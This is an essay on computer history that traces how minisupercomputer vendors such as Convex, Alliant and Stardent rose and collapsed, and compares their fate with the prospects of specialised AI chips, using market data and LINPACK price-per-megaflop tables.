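# The collapse of the minisupercomputer and the prospects of specialised AI chips

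## Minisupercomputers, workstations and AI chips

A minisupercomputer was a small, fast computer for scientific and engineering calculation. In the 1980s, a university department or design office could buy one for roughly a tenth of the price of a supercomputer. Its speed came from vector hardware, circuits that apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. By 1995 almost all the firms that sold these machines had failed or sold themselves to larger firms. Much of the work had moved to scientific workstations, smaller computers built around a microprocessor, the kind of chip that also runs a personal computer.

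Artificial intelligence now has its own specialised hardware. Training a neural network means setting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference means running the finished model. Both consist mostly of one kind of arithmetic, repeated an enormous number of times. The term "AI accelerator" covers two kinds of chip that do this work: GPUs, which are graphics processors that have become programmable for other tasks, and specialised AI chips designed mainly for neural networks, such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. Whether general-purpose chips could displace AI accelerators, as they did minisupercomputers, depends on what "general-purpose" means.

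### One loop on two processors

A very short program is enough to show the difference between scalar and vector processing. Take two arrays (numbered lists), a and b, with 64 numbers in each, and add them pair by pair into a third array, c:

```
for i = 1 to 64:
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

A scalar processor handles one number at a time. A vector processor has instructions that apply to the whole row.

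| Step | Scalar processor | Vector processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load a[i] | Set the row length to 64 |
| 2 | Load b[i] | Load a[1] to a[64] |
| 3 | Add the two numbers | Load b[1] to b[64] |
| 4 | Store the sum in c[i] | Add all 64 pairs |
| 5 | Increase i by one | Store c[1] to c[64] |
| 6 | Return to step 1 unless i has passed 64 | (finished) |

The scalar processor goes through its six steps 64 times, which makes 384 instructions. The vector processor needs five.

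That does not make it 77 times faster, because the 64 additions do not happen all at once. The adder works like an assembly line. It splits each addition into stages, and a new pair of numbers enters at each tick of the processor's clock while earlier pairs move along. Loading and storing work the same way, and a good design overlaps them with the additions. Suppose the scalar processor completes one instruction per tick, and the vector processor needs 20 ticks to fill its assembly lines and then delivers one sum per tick. The loop takes 384 ticks on the scalar processor and 84 on the vector processor, which is about 4.6 times faster. With arrays of only four numbers, both take 24 ticks. Hardware of the period could do better on long arrays. In *The Graphics Supercomputer*, Bell and Worley (1989) estimated that each cycle of the vector unit in the Titan, a computer from their own company,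 Ardent, did the work of about sixteen scalar instructions.

The memory has to supply two numbers and store one at every tick, so designers divided it into banks that could be accessed in turn. Datapro Research Corporation's *Minisupercomputers* (1988), a survey for computer buyers, reported that minisupercomputers usually had 32 to 64 banks and supercomputers 128 or 256.

Vector instructions don't help with some loops. If the line above is changed to c[i] = c[i-1] + a[i], which computes a running total, each addition must wait for the previous one to finish. Code with many "if, then" choices causes similar trouble. Such code is called scalar code because it handles one number at a time, and it gains nothing from vector hardware. Every vector computer needed a scalar processor to run such code, and Datapro's *Minisupercomputers* warned buyers that a slow one would hold back the whole machine.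 If a program spends half its running time on scalar code, even an infinitely fast vector unit can only halve the total.

### Two classes of computer

According to Bell and Worley, price was the main difference between classes of computer. Datapro found minisupercomputers on sale in 1988 for about $100,000 to more than $1 million, when the cheapest machine from Cray, the leading supercomputer maker, started at $2.5 million. Five years later, in *New Microprocessor Standards and Markets, Part I*, Bell (1993) put minisupercomputers at $300,000 to $3 million and supercomputers at $2 million to $32 million. Prices changed, but a ratio of roughly one to ten fairly summarises both sets of figures. The two classes overlapped in speed. Datapro gave peak rates of 10 to 200 megaflops (millions of floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, per second) for minisupercomputers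 and about 100 to nearly 10,000 megaflops for supercomputers.

The typical buyer of a minisupercomputer was a department whose engineers simulated the air flow around a wing or searched seismic data for oil. Many of them would have preferred a supercomputer but could not afford one. Most of the machines combined vector hardware with a few processors. The largest models from the two leading vendors, Convex and Alliant, had up to four and up to eight processors respectively. The term also covered machines without conventional vector hardware, sold by two newer firms, Multiflow and Cydrome. These machines relied on a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, to pack many operations into one very long instruction.

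A scientific workstation served one person or a small group. In *Toward a History of (Personal) Workstations*, the computer designer Gordon Bell, who had run engineering at Digital Equipment Corporation, defined a workstation as a large and expensive personal computer on which a professional does both everyday tasks and the work of the profession. He put the price at $10,000 to over $100,000 in 1985, and attributed it to employers weighing the price against the user's salary. By 1993 his range had dropped to between $4,000 and $100,000.

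The workstation contained a microprocessor with fast floating-point arithmetic. IBM's POWERstation 320, for example, started at $12,995 (Business Wire, *RISC system/6000 POWERstations AND POWERservers set the pace for price/performance*, 1990). Its processor had no vector instructions, but it could start up to four ordinary instructions in one tick. Ideally, that would cut the loop above from 384 ticks to 96. The real gain was smaller because three of the six steps had to access memory one at a time.

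The prices of minisupercomputers and workstations met at around $100,000. Alliant's cheapest new minisupercomputer cost $99,900 in 1988, and the fastest deskside machine in IBM's 1990 family cost $92,885. Ardent designed the Titan to fit both classes, putting vector units next to microprocessors, and sold it as both a supercomputer and a workstation. Price alone therefore does not always distinguish the two classes, and the user and the processor must also be considered.

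### From the CPU to the single-model chip

Today's chips range from general-purpose to specialised. The CPU, the central processor of an ordinary computer, is at the general-purpose end. It can run an operating system, a spreadsheet or, slowly, a neural network. Much of its circuitry keeps a few streams of instructions moving through code whose next step is hard to predict. The workstation microprocessor of 1990 was an early CPU of this kind, and current ones have added short vector instructions.

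GPUs suit work that repeats the same small calculation many times, such as drawing an image made of millions of points, because groups of their arithmetic units carry out one instruction together on different numbers. Researchers also use them for weather models, molecular simulation and AI, so "general-purpose accelerator" is a reasonable name ("accelerator" because a CPU still runs the program around them). Like the vector computers of the 1980s, they handle unpredictable branching badly, since it leaves many of the units idle. The hardware of a specialised machine from 1988 is therefore more like a general-purpose accelerator of 2026 than like a TPU, which complicates any simple comparison.

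TPU-like chips are even more specialised, with most of their arithmetic circuitry devoted to multiplying matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers used in neural networks. GPU makers have added matrix units too, so the two kinds of chip now differ less than they did. A TPU is still programmable and can train and run many designs of neural network, but it would be a poor choice for most other software.

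Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes how the company spreads Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters, over many wafers, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. The parameters are stored in memory, so the same wafers can hold a different model later.

The most specialised chips are built for a single type of model, or even for one model. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's weights (its parameters) into the circuits themselves, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) presents this as a way around the limits that memory speed and power set on inference. The first Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. According to *AMD Bought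 a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), it produces 16,960 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, roughly 48 times the rate of Nvidia's GPUs. A customer can adjust the model by attaching a small set of extra parameters, but any larger change requires a new chip, and such a chip cannot be used for training.

Bell and Worley described the same trade-off in 1989, when they compared a vector unit with a circuit that could only draw graphics. The vector unit might be somewhat slower at drawing, but it kept its speed over a far wider range of problems. They had vector units to sell, but the Taalas chip, a specialised design, supports their argument because it offers a very large gain on one model and cannot be used for any other.

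### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

So far "general" has meant flexible, or able to run many kinds of program. People also use "general-purpose" for mass-market products, which sell in large numbers to many kinds of buyer, and for off-the-shelf hardware, which a manufacturer can put together from standard parts. (A chip is off-the-shelf if it is itself a standard part and works with ordinary memory and circuit boards.) These properties are easy to confuse because they often go together, but a product can have any one of them without the others.

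The term "general-purpose" was already used inconsistently in 1989. Bell's *Technical Computing Alternatives* applied it to the big vector supercomputers because they suited every kind of scientific calculation. The paper with Worley, published the same year, used it for the range of machines from office mainframes to personal computers and workstations, and treated the Cray line separately as the pursuit of peak speed. Both uses make sense, since supercomputers were flexible within science but almost nobody owned one.

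The microprocessor of 1990 was general-purpose in all three ways. It was flexible enough for IBM's announcement to offer closely related machines for molecular modelling, desktop publishing and stock trading. Its market was large. The figures in Bell's 1989 article show shipments of about 290,000 workstations that year, against 600 minisupercomputers. It was also a standard part. Bell recalled in a 1993 briefing that Motorola's 68000 family went into workstations from Sun and Apollo and into Apple's Macintosh. The same briefing predicted that one microprocessor design would serve in everything from hand-held computers to supercomputers, as well as in cars and printers. By 1995 Intel had a contract for a supercomputer with 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, chips it intended for the next generation of PCs. Microprocessor Report's editorial *The Death of the Superprocessor* (1995) credited the low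 price of such machines to the efficiencies of mass-market chips.

Not every workstation chip fits this description. IBM put its 1990 POWER processor in its own computers, and Bell disparagingly called designs that only their maker used "vanity" architectures. The description holds for the microprocessor as a type of product, but less well for some of the individual chips that did the minisupercomputer's work.

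Minisupercomputers had more of the three properties than their reputation suggests. They were flexible, since nearly all ran the Unix operating system and Convex offered more than 200 applications from other firms. They were also partly off-the-shelf. Datapro's survey reports that their makers used mostly cheap, standard microprocessor technology, though it also lists gate arrays in the Alliant and Convex processors. Gate arrays are half-finished chips that a customer has wired to its own design. But minisupercomputers clearly lacked a mass market.

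A data-centre GPU of 2026 is clearly flexible, but much less clearly a mass-market product. It sells in large numbers, but mainly to cloud companies and AI developers, who want it for AI. It is also not off-the-shelf hardware in the old sense, because it has stacks of special high-speed memory beside the processor in the same package, has dedicated links to neighbouring GPUs, and needs more power and cooling than an office computer can provide. The gaming GPU in a home PC is much easier to call a mass-market chip. The two products share programming software and some design work, so how separate they are is debatable.

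### What could displace what

"General-purpose chips will win" can be more than one prediction, depending on what "general-purpose" means. One possibility is that GPUs could replace specialised AI chips such as the TPU and Trainium. GPUs are more flexible, but both kinds of chip go into the same data centres and depend on costly memory and packaging. Workstations sold in far greater numbers than minisupercomputers because they attracted buyers who had never wanted a minisupercomputer. Data-centre GPUs have no obvious equivalent group of buyers, except perhaps gamers.

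Mass-market chips, such as PC processors and gaming GPUs, could instead replace all data-centre AI accelerators, including data-centre GPUs as well as TPUs. Mass-market chips have millions of buyers who do not care about training neural networks, just as most buyers of microprocessors in 1990 did not care about simulating air flow. This scenario is the closest match to what happened to the minisupercomputer.

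The reverse case, in which specialised chips replace GPUs, becomes plausible if one kind of calculation grows so large, and stays the same for so long, that customers stop paying for flexibility they never use. AMD, which makes GPUs, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, so at least one GPU maker considers the possibility worth spending money on.

Any of these could happen in inference without happening in training. A chip with a model's weights fixed in its circuits might take over a great deal of inference from GPUs, but every training run would still need other hardware.

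## How the minisupercomputer market grew and failed

In the early 1980s, an engineering department that wanted its own computer often bought a VAX, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A department that outgrew its VAX had no obvious replacement, because the next big step in speed was a Cray supercomputer, which it could not afford. Two firms started in 1982 to sell machines between a VAX and a Cray in speed and price. Steve Wallach, who had managed advanced development at the minicomputer maker Data General, co-founded Convex that year, according to the Computer History Museum. Alliant started in May, according to Hawick's *Alliant Computer Systems Corporation*. Both firms introduced their first machines in 1985.

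DEC unintentionally helped the start-ups. It was pursuing IBM's business customers, and Datapro's *Minisupercomputers* reports a common view that it was neglecting engineers and scientists. The start-ups made it easy for those customers to leave DEC. Their compilers accepted DEC's additions to Fortran, so a customer could often move a program by recompiling it. Convex also sold software that imitated the VAX's command language and text editor.

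Sales grew fast. Convex's revenue rose from $40.2 million in 1986 to $69.6 million in 1987, with a profit of $8.8 million, and Alliant's rose from $30.8 million to $53.8 million, with a profit of $3.6 million. The market research firm International Data Corporation forecast that combined sales of minisupercomputers and parallel computers (machines that split a job among many processors) would grow by 46% a year from 1986 to 1991, a more than sixfold increase. It expected sales of medium-sized computers as a whole to grow by only 7% a year.

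This growth attracted other firms, and entry was fairly easy. A newcomer could buy standard chips, adapt the Unix operating system and sell to the same dissatisfied VAX owners. Gould and Multiflow entered in 1987 and Cydrome in January 1988. By June 1988 Datapro counted more than two dozen vendors competing for these customers.

Some of the early growth had come at the expense of an older firm, Floating Point Systems of Portland, Oregon. It made fast processors that customers attached to a VAX or a mainframe, and until about 1985 it had much of this market to itself. Its sales fell from $126 million in 1985 to $84.3 million in 1987, when it lost $29.2 million, and it cut its workforce from 1,600 to 800. Culler Scientific, which launched its machines in 1986, failed a year later. In June 1987, while Convex and Alliant were still reporting record sales, Datamation (1987) warned that a shakeout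 might be coming.

### The summer of 1988

The shakeout came a year later. As Gibson (1988), in *Too many minisupers and not enough buyers*, told the readers of the trade weekly Computerworld that September, five vendors got into trouble within a few months:

- Celerity Computing, facing bankruptcy, sold its assets to Floating Point Systems, which was losing money itself.
- Alliant reported the first quarterly loss in its history.
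- Saxpy Computer, also facing bankruptcy, looked for a buyer.
- Multiflow laid off workers.
- Cydrome lost its main sales partner. Prime Computer, which had been selling Cydrome's machine under its own name, gave up because of slow sales and wrote off millions of dollars.

Richard Shaffer, who published a computer industry newsletter, told Gibson that the market was "big enough to support only one or two companies", and that prices would suffer as long as there were more. Prices were already falling. Alliant had released its $99,900 model in October 1987, and by March 1988 both leaders had faster second-generation machines to sell. Gibson found that the lower prices mainly benefited organisations that already wanted such a machine and attracted few others. In most young computer markets, lower prices would have brought in new kinds of buyer.

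Unix probably made the price war worse. Customers could move their programs to another Unix machine if their vendor failed, which reassured them but also gave them less reason to stay with any one vendor. Gibson expected Unix to open the market to competitive bidding "as never before".

Shaffer gave Convex the best chance of survival because it had come first, was well known and had the software. Gibson thought even the survivors might lose the market to IBM and DEC, which could wait while smaller firms created it. The article mentions workstations only as the front end to another kind of computer. At the time, workstation makers looked more like allies than competitors. Datapro's survey reports that Sun, Apollo and Silicon Graphics had all signed agreements under which they and minisupercomputer firms marketed each other's products.

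### Six hundred machines a year

In December 1989, Bell published a table of the computers in technical use that showed how small the minisupercomputer market was. The table used figures from the research firm Dataquest. Four of its rows are enough to compare the classes of computer. The last column gives each class's combined capacity for general scientific work, in units of one eight-processor Cray Y-MP, Cray's top model at the time.

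| Class | Shipped in 1989 | Installed | Capacity, in Cray Y-MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific workstation | 290,000 | 400,000 | 580 |
| Minisupercomputer | 600 | 1,600 | 32 |
| Mainframe with vector hardware | 1,600 | 8,300 | 46 |
| Supercomputer | 130 | 450 | 100 |

Workstations outsold minisupercomputers by almost 500 to one and had about eighteen times their combined computing capacity. That capacity was spread over hundreds of thousands of desks, and much of it must have been used for drawing and word processing, so the comparison overstates how much heavy calculation workstations did. Bell counted five firms selling minisupercomputers, at least two more preparing to, and eight that had already failed.

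Bell had a stake in the matter as chief scientist of Stardent, whose machines competed with minisupercomputers, and his article argued that technical users were moving to smaller computers. But the vendors' own figures suggest that 600 was, if anything, too high. Convex had installed 260 machines by the spring of 1988 and 950 by early 1992, or about 180 a year. Alliant installed a little over 100 a year in the same period. Multiflow sold about 125 in total, according to the IT History Society's *Multiflow*. The smaller vendors, most of which were struggling, would have had to sell almost half of Bell's 600.

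### Multiflow and Stardent

Multiflow had the most original design of the group. Its founders had developed the long-instruction method at Yale and the Courant Institute in New York, and in 1984 they started the company to sell machines that used it. It had installed 33 by the spring of 1988, but it never sold more than $15 million of machines in a year, according to Tech Monitor, a trade news service. It had raised $50 million in venture capital, or about $400,000 for every machine it ever sold, which was also the price of the largest model it was delivering in 1988.

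Raising more money was Multiflow's most pressing concern for about two years before it closed. A merger with Adage, a firm with cash but few products, fell through because Adage's shareholders thought it too risky. Distributors in Europe and a $30 million agreement for Japan did not bring in enough sales. In March 1990 a large computer company withdrew from a deal to invest in Multiflow, which then went into liquidation. Intel had paid Multiflow $4 million for rights to its compiler technology a month earlier.

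Stardent was formed from two failed companies, Ardent in California and Stellar in Massachusetts. Both made graphics supercomputers, which combined fast calculation with three-dimensional displays and cost more than most workstations. In *The Ardent Titan, part 2* (MathWorks, 2013), Cleve Moler, a founder of the software company MathWorks who worked at Ardent in the late 1980s, describes what went wrong there. Ardent's computer, the Titan, came out late and was more expensive, bigger and noisier than planned. It also needed a 220-volt supply. Most programs that customers had been running on VAXes and Sun workstations were hard to convert for vector hardware, although the big applications on Cray machines had been converted years before. Because each Titan cost over $100,000, customers took a long time to decide and often wanted competing vendors to run benchmarks first.

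Moler considers competition the biggest problem. Stellar was selling to the same customers, and workstations from Sun and Silicon Graphics were becoming faster. Early in 1989 Forest Baskett, a vice president at Silicon Graphics, gave a talk at Stanford titled something like "Vector Computing is Dead". Moler went to the front of the room with the Titan's latest performance figures to refute him, but now thinks Baskett was right.

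That autumn the two firms' investors forced them to merge. Tech Monitor reported that the new company, Stardent, had about 400 employees and immediately dismissed 100. It then cancelled its planned mid-range machine, the Stiletto, although Tech Monitor found that customers had already placed orders and some test sites had received one. Stardent transferred development of the Titan line to its largest investor, the Japanese company Kubota, and moved down to the Vistra, a desktop workstation with an Intel microprocessor. Tech Monitor estimated that only about 100 Vistras reached customers.

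In the autumn of 1991 Tech Monitor reported that Stardent had decided to liquidate. Moler puts investors' losses in Stardent and its two predecessors at hundreds of millions of dollars. Stardent's visualisation software did better than its hardware and went to a new company, AVS, led by Stardent's chief executive. Multiflow had likewise found a buyer for its compiler after failing to sell enough computers.

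### Alliant and the Intel i860

Alliant tried to save itself by giving up its custom processors. At the end of the 1980s it replaced its earlier machines with the FX/2800, which was built around Intel's i860 microprocessor. Hawick notes that the machine was called a "standards based supercomputer". In principle, switching to Intel's chip was a sensible response to the microprocessor, since Intel would now pay to develop it.

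In November 1991, after a series of quarterly losses, Alliant introduced the Campus/800, which linked up to 800 i860 processors for a rated speed of 32,000 megaflops (Tech Monitor, 1991). The following year the company dismissed all but 60 of its 225 employees and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under American law protects a firm from its creditors while it reorganises. According to Tech Monitor, Alliant suspended development of new computers and kept a small staff to serve about 600 existing customers.

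Alliant may have failed because it chose the wrong chip. Moler calls the i860 "ill-fated", and Stardent had no success with it either. Or the strategy of buying processors from another company may itself have been weak, because competitors could buy the same ones. Alliant could then offer customers something different only in the hardware and software that made many chips work together, and in 1991 few customers had programs that could use 800 processors. Convex later tried the same strategy with a different chip and a much stronger partner, and its results make the second explanation more likely.

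### Convex, the last of the leaders

Shaffer was right about Convex. The company grew for 27 quarters in a row before it reported its first loss, in the second quarter of 1991. In the third quarter it lost $8.5 million on revenue of $40.5 million. John Hughes, who ran its European business, told Tech Monitor early in 1992 that Convex had lost money because the recession had squeezed margins and customers had stopped buying older models while they waited for the C-3800. This was a new top-end machine with chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon. Convex did not start shipping it until September 1991 and delivered only one that quarter.

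On that account the trouble was temporary, and the evidence available in early 1992 was consistent with this. Convex delivered six of the new machines in the last quarter of 1991, for more than $2 million each, and one of its computers had replaced a Cray at the University of London. Convex's annual sales were around $200 million, about five times the 1986 figure. They had grown by about 38% a year, not far below the forecast that had drawn so many firms into the market.

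In 1992 Hewlett-Packard took a 5% stake in Convex, which agreed to use Hewlett-Packard's microprocessors in future machines. Tech Monitor reported that Convex had previously planned to use a chip from MIPS Computer Systems. The alliance's first product was the Exemplar, a parallel computer built from Hewlett-Packard's processors. Convex also continued its vector line and released another generation, the C4.

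The C4 and Exemplar lines together could not make up for Convex's loss of older business. Tech Monitor reports that in the second quarter of 1994 the company lost $31.8 million on sales of $35 million, down 22% on the year before, and wrote down its C3 line because the C4 was better value. It also reports that Convex shipped 62 Exemplars in 1994, but that 39 went to existing owners of its vector machines, so the new product was bringing in few new buyers. Convex delivered just eight C4s in the final quarter, for $8 million in all, according to the same reports.

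In 1994, Convex lost $61 million, and its sales fell by a quarter to $144 million. In September 1995, Hewlett-Packard agreed to buy the rest of the company for $150 million in shares, which was below the market price. Tech Monitor attributed the deal partly to customers wanting a single supplier and some assurance that Convex would survive. The Dead Supercomputer Project's *Convex Computer Corporation* dates the purchase to 1994, but the Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard Co. to Buy Supercomputer Maker* (1995) reported the announcement on 23 September 1995.

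### Weighing the causes

Overcrowding explains the first failures much better than competition from workstations, which came too late to cause them. IBM's POWERstations, the best-known challengers to the minisupercomputer, did not appear until February 1990, well over a year after the summer in which Celerity and Saxpy ran out of money. Multiflow closed a month after the IBM launch, but it had been short of funds for two years. Every vendor had to fund its own hardware design, compiler and sales force, and most had only a few dozen sales a year. Firms that had entered the market late were still failing in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Ailing San Diego Computer Maker Closes Its Doors* describes the end of Supercomputing Solutions, a four-year-old company whose machine cost $400,000 or more. Analysts blamed its troubles on high development costs.

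However, the two causes overlapped. By 1989 Ardent's sales staff were losing time and customers to workstations. That October, McCalpin (1989) joined an online discussion, in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, of a claim from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that the best microprocessors had overtaken supercomputers on scalar code. The industry adopted "killer micros" from the title as a name for microprocessors that took work from larger, custom-built computers. The POWERstations therefore strengthened a trend that people in the business had noticed a year earlier.

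Cheaper supercomputers did less damage than many people expected. In October 1987 ETA Systems, a subsidiary of Control Data, announced two models at $850,000 and $1.2 million, aimed at the market between minisupercomputers and full supercomputers. It had shipped 16 by September 1988. In April 1989 Control Data closed ETA, after operating losses of about $100 million in 1988 and total sales of 34 machines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Control Data to Eliminate Costly Supercomputer Line*. Cray's small model, a $300,000 version of the Y-MP that DEC agreed to distribute, worried Convex's shareholders around the end of 1991. Hughes replied that Cray had taken 50 orders in five months while Convex sold more than 200 competing machines. He had reason to play down the threat, but Convex's first loss came before Cray's agreement with DEC.

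IBM was probably the more serious competitor from above. It sold vector hardware as an addition to its 3090 mainframes, so it could sell to existing customers without the heavy selling costs of a start-up. Bell's table shows almost three times as many vector mainframes as minisupercomputers shipped in 1989. Shaffer doubted that the two were substitutes, because he thought customers wanted a fast computer on their network, not an attachment to a mainframe. Even so, an organisation that had just added vector hardware to its mainframe had less reason to buy a Convex. DEC may have taken some sales from the smaller firms without shipping a minisupercomputer, because the industry expected it to release one by 1989 and loyal VAX owners could wait.

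There is little evidence that falling defence spending played a part. The National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing* explains that American supercomputing grew with government funding for codebreaking and nuclear weapons. Minisupercomputer firms also sold to military suppliers, and Multiflow's customers included Sikorsky and Grumman. But the shakeout of 1988 came before the end of the Cold War and the deep cuts that followed. Convex was also less exposed to those cuts than a specialist military supplier. In early 1992 about 40% of its machines were in Europe, and its customers included oil companies, car makers and weather forecasters. Defence cuts may have deepened the losses of 1993 and 1994, but Hughes did not mention defence cuts when he explained the losses of 1991.

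Convex's last years suggest that overcrowding was not the only reason the minisupercomputer market failed. By the end of 1992 Multiflow, Stardent and Floating Point Systems had gone and Alliant was bankrupt, which left roughly the one or two firms that Shaffer thought the market could support. If too many vendors had been the only problem, Convex should have prospered, but its sales fell by more than a quarter between 1991 and 1994. The late C-3800 can explain a bad year in 1991, but hardly a worse one three years later, when Convex had newer machines to sell. Convex had already recognised a different source of competition by November 1991, when it launched its smallest model to compete mainly with servers from Sun and Silicon Graphics, two of the workstation makers that had been helping to sell minisupercomputers in 1988.

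## What workstations could and could not do for the money

A customer choosing between a Convex and a workstation maker's server in 1991 could compare them on LINPACK, probably the most quoted scientific benchmark of the time. It measures, in megaflops, how fast a computer solves a set of linear equations. The usual version had 100 equations with 100 unknowns (n=100), and its rules forbade any change to the Fortran code, even to the comments. Dividing a computer's price by its LINPACK speed gives a price per megaflop.

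### Price per megaflop in 1988 and 1990

| Computer | Date | Starting price | Megaflops, n=100 | Price per megaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliant FX/80 | September 1988 | $299,000 | 8.5 to 10.9 | $27,400 |
| IBM POWERstation 530 | February 1990 | $42,705 | 10.9 | $3,920 |
| IBM POWERstation 320 | February 1990 | $12,995 | 7.4 | $1,760 |

The Alliant figures come from the buyer's table in *Too many minisupers and not enough buyers*, and the IBM figures from the Business Wire announcement. The last column uses the higher of the Alliant's two speeds. The lower one would raise its price per megaflop to $35,200. Even at the higher speed, a megaflop from Alliant cost seven times as much as one from the 530 and almost sixteen times as much as one from the 320.

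The comparison is rougher than the table makes it look. The two price lists are seventeen months apart, and computers of every kind were getting cheaper. The $12,995 POWERstation had only 8 megabytes of memory and relied on a network server to store its programs and data. A version that could work alone cost $14,945. IBM had also measured the POWERstation's speeds on test systems and would not guarantee them. The Alliant could hold 256 megabytes of memory and serve up to 64 users. But its base price may not have included all eight processors it could hold, in which case a full machine cost more than $27,400 per megaflop.

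These differences matter, but they can hardly explain a gap of seven to sixteen times. Part of that gap had opened before IBM's launch. In early 1988 Tech Monitor expected Ardent's Titan to start at $80,000 with a LINPACK speed of 6 megaflops, or about $13,300 per megaflop, half the Alliant figure.

### What the small benchmark left out

A 10-megaflop computer finishes the n=100 test in about seven hundredths of a second, so the result is a poor guide to how it will handle a job that runs all night. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) also gives results for 1,000 equations (n=1000). For this larger test, people could rewrite the solving routine to suit their machine. Dongarra warned readers not to judge a computer's overall performance by either test, because both cover only one kind of problem.

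Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ + 2n² operations. The larger test therefore needs almost 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the small one, on 100 times as much data, which suits vector hardware. In the small test, vector instructions work on columns of at most 100 numbers, which get shorter as the calculation goes on, so the processor spends much of its time filling its pipelines. The small test also has too little work to divide among several processors.

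The four-processor Convex C-240 and IBM's RS/6000-550, a faster relative of the 530, both reached 26 megaflops at n=100. At n=1000 the Convex reached 166 megaflops, more than twice the IBM's 70.

Most of that difference came from the number of processors. At n=1000 the C-240 was 3.8 times as fast as the single-processor C-210, which scored 44. At n=100 it was only 1.5 times as fast, and four processors were no faster than three. The IBM workstation, with one processor, was faster than the C-210 on both tests.

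An even closer match is the C-210 against the POWERstation 530. Both ran at 25 megahertz and had a theoretical peak of 50 megaflops. The Convex scored 17 and 44 on the two tests, and the IBM scored 15 and 42. (The 530 had scored 10.9 on the first test at launch, so better compilers had probably made the same hardware more than a third faster.) The C-210 cost about $635,000 in 1988 with 32 megabytes of memory, and the 530 cost $42,705 in 1990 with 16. For one person running one program, the Convex offered about the same speed at about fifteen times the price.

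But adding workstations was a poor way to match the C-240 on one large problem. In Dongarra's table, a cluster of eight IBM workstations reached 269 megaflops on 1,000 equations, only 2.6 times the speed of one workstation. Eight processors in Convex's newest machine, the C-3880, were seven times as fast as one. The Convex processors shared a single memory, while the workstations had to send each other data over a network. With 10,000 equations, the cluster ran about seven times as fast as a single workstation, because each machine had far more arithmetic to do between messages. The cluster would also have suited a department with eight separate jobs to run.

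### The HP 735 and the Convex C-3810

By March 1993 a workstation had nearly caught up with the newest Convex processor. Hewlett-Packard's 9000/735 scored 41 and 107 on the two tests, compared with 44 and 113 for the C-3810, a C-3800 with one processor. The workstation had the advantage of being newer, since Hewlett-Packard announced it over a year after the Convex went on sale.

The 735 started at $34,795, according to both the computer magazine BYTE and the company's announcement, which Taylor (1992) posted online in *Re: New HP Workstations*. The price of the C-3810 has to be estimated. An eight-processor C-3880 cost $8 million, or $1 million per processor. Tech Monitor later reported that the single-processor C4 cost $750,000, about half as much as the C3 model it replaced, which implies that the C3 model cost about $1.5 million. A C-3810 therefore probably cost 29 to 43 times as much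 as the workstation that nearly equalled it.

A comparison with a small Cray does not depend on this estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991) put the price of the Y-MP EL at $300,000 to $1 million. With one processor, it scored 32 at n=100 and 107 at n=1000. The 735 was faster on the small test and equal on the large one, and it cost about a ninth of the Cray's lowest price.

The next table lists these machines with Dongarra's speeds and the starting prices nearest to each launch. It uses the higher estimate for the C-3810.

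| Computer (processors) | Price and year | Megaflops, n=100 | Megaflops, n=1000 | Dollars per megaflop, n=100 | Dollars per megaflop, n=1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliant FX/80 (8) | $299,000, 1988 | 10 | 69 | 29,900 | 4,300 |
| Convex C-210 (1) | $635,000, 1988 | 17 | 44 | 37,400 | 14,400 |
| Convex C-240 (4) | $1.3 million, 1988 | 26 | 166 | 50,000 | 7,800 |
| IBM POWERstation 530 (1) | $42,705, 1990 | 15 | 42 | 2,850 | 1,020 |
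| Convex C-3810 (1) | $1.5 million, 1991 | 44 | 113 | 34,100 | 13,300 |
| Cray Y-MP EL (1) | $300,000, 1991 | 32 | 107 | 9,400 | 2,800 |
| HP 9000/735 (1) | $34,795, 1992 | 41 | 107 | 850 | 330 |
| DEC 3000-400 (1) | $14,995, 1992 | 26 | 90 | 580 | 170 |

Minisupercomputers with several processors compared better with workstations on the large test. The FX/80 cost about ten times as much per megaflop as the POWERstation 530 at n=100, but only about four times as much at n=1000. The workstations still cost less per megaflop in every comparison. By the end of 1992 DEC was offering a $14,995 workstation that equalled the C-240 on the small test and ran at more than half its speed on the large one.

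Convex responded with the C4. Tech Monitor reported that one C4 processor could run up to six times as fast as its predecessor. Even at six times the speed on LINPACK, the C4 would have cost about $1,100 per megaflop at n=1000, more than three times as much as the older HP 735.

For the extra money, Convex customers mostly got more capacity, whether or not they needed it. The C-3800 could hold 4 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as the 735, and up to eight processors that could work on one problem.

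### One chip against six boards

Each C-3800 processor filled six circuit boards. VAXBARN's *Convex C3880*, a page about a surviving example, lists two boards each for vector work, scalar work and memory. Convex had chosen gallium arsenide because its transistors switch faster than silicon ones. But each chip held at most 45,000 gates, the basic circuits of digital logic, so a processor needed many chips, and sending signals between them added delay. The C-3800's clock ran at 60 megahertz.

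Hewlett-Packard put the 735's processor, including its floating-point unit, on one chip. The chip was made in CMOS, the ordinary silicon process, and ran at 99 megahertz. Although CMOS transistors were slower, the processor was faster because its signals had less far to travel. Makers of large computers understood that long signal paths were a problem. In the 1989 killer-micro discussion that McCalpin joined, Donald Lindsay of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that a big processor had once needed about 10,000 chips and now needed about 100. He expected the number to fall to about ten.

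Microprocessors had also copied the vector computer's best idea, a floating-point unit that works like an assembly line. IBM's could complete a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, which gave a workstation the same peak speed as a C-210 at the same clock speed. But Preston Briggs of Rice University, who had been writing code for Intel's i860 by hand, reported in the same discussion that the chip was really fast only on programs that would also have suited a vector machine.

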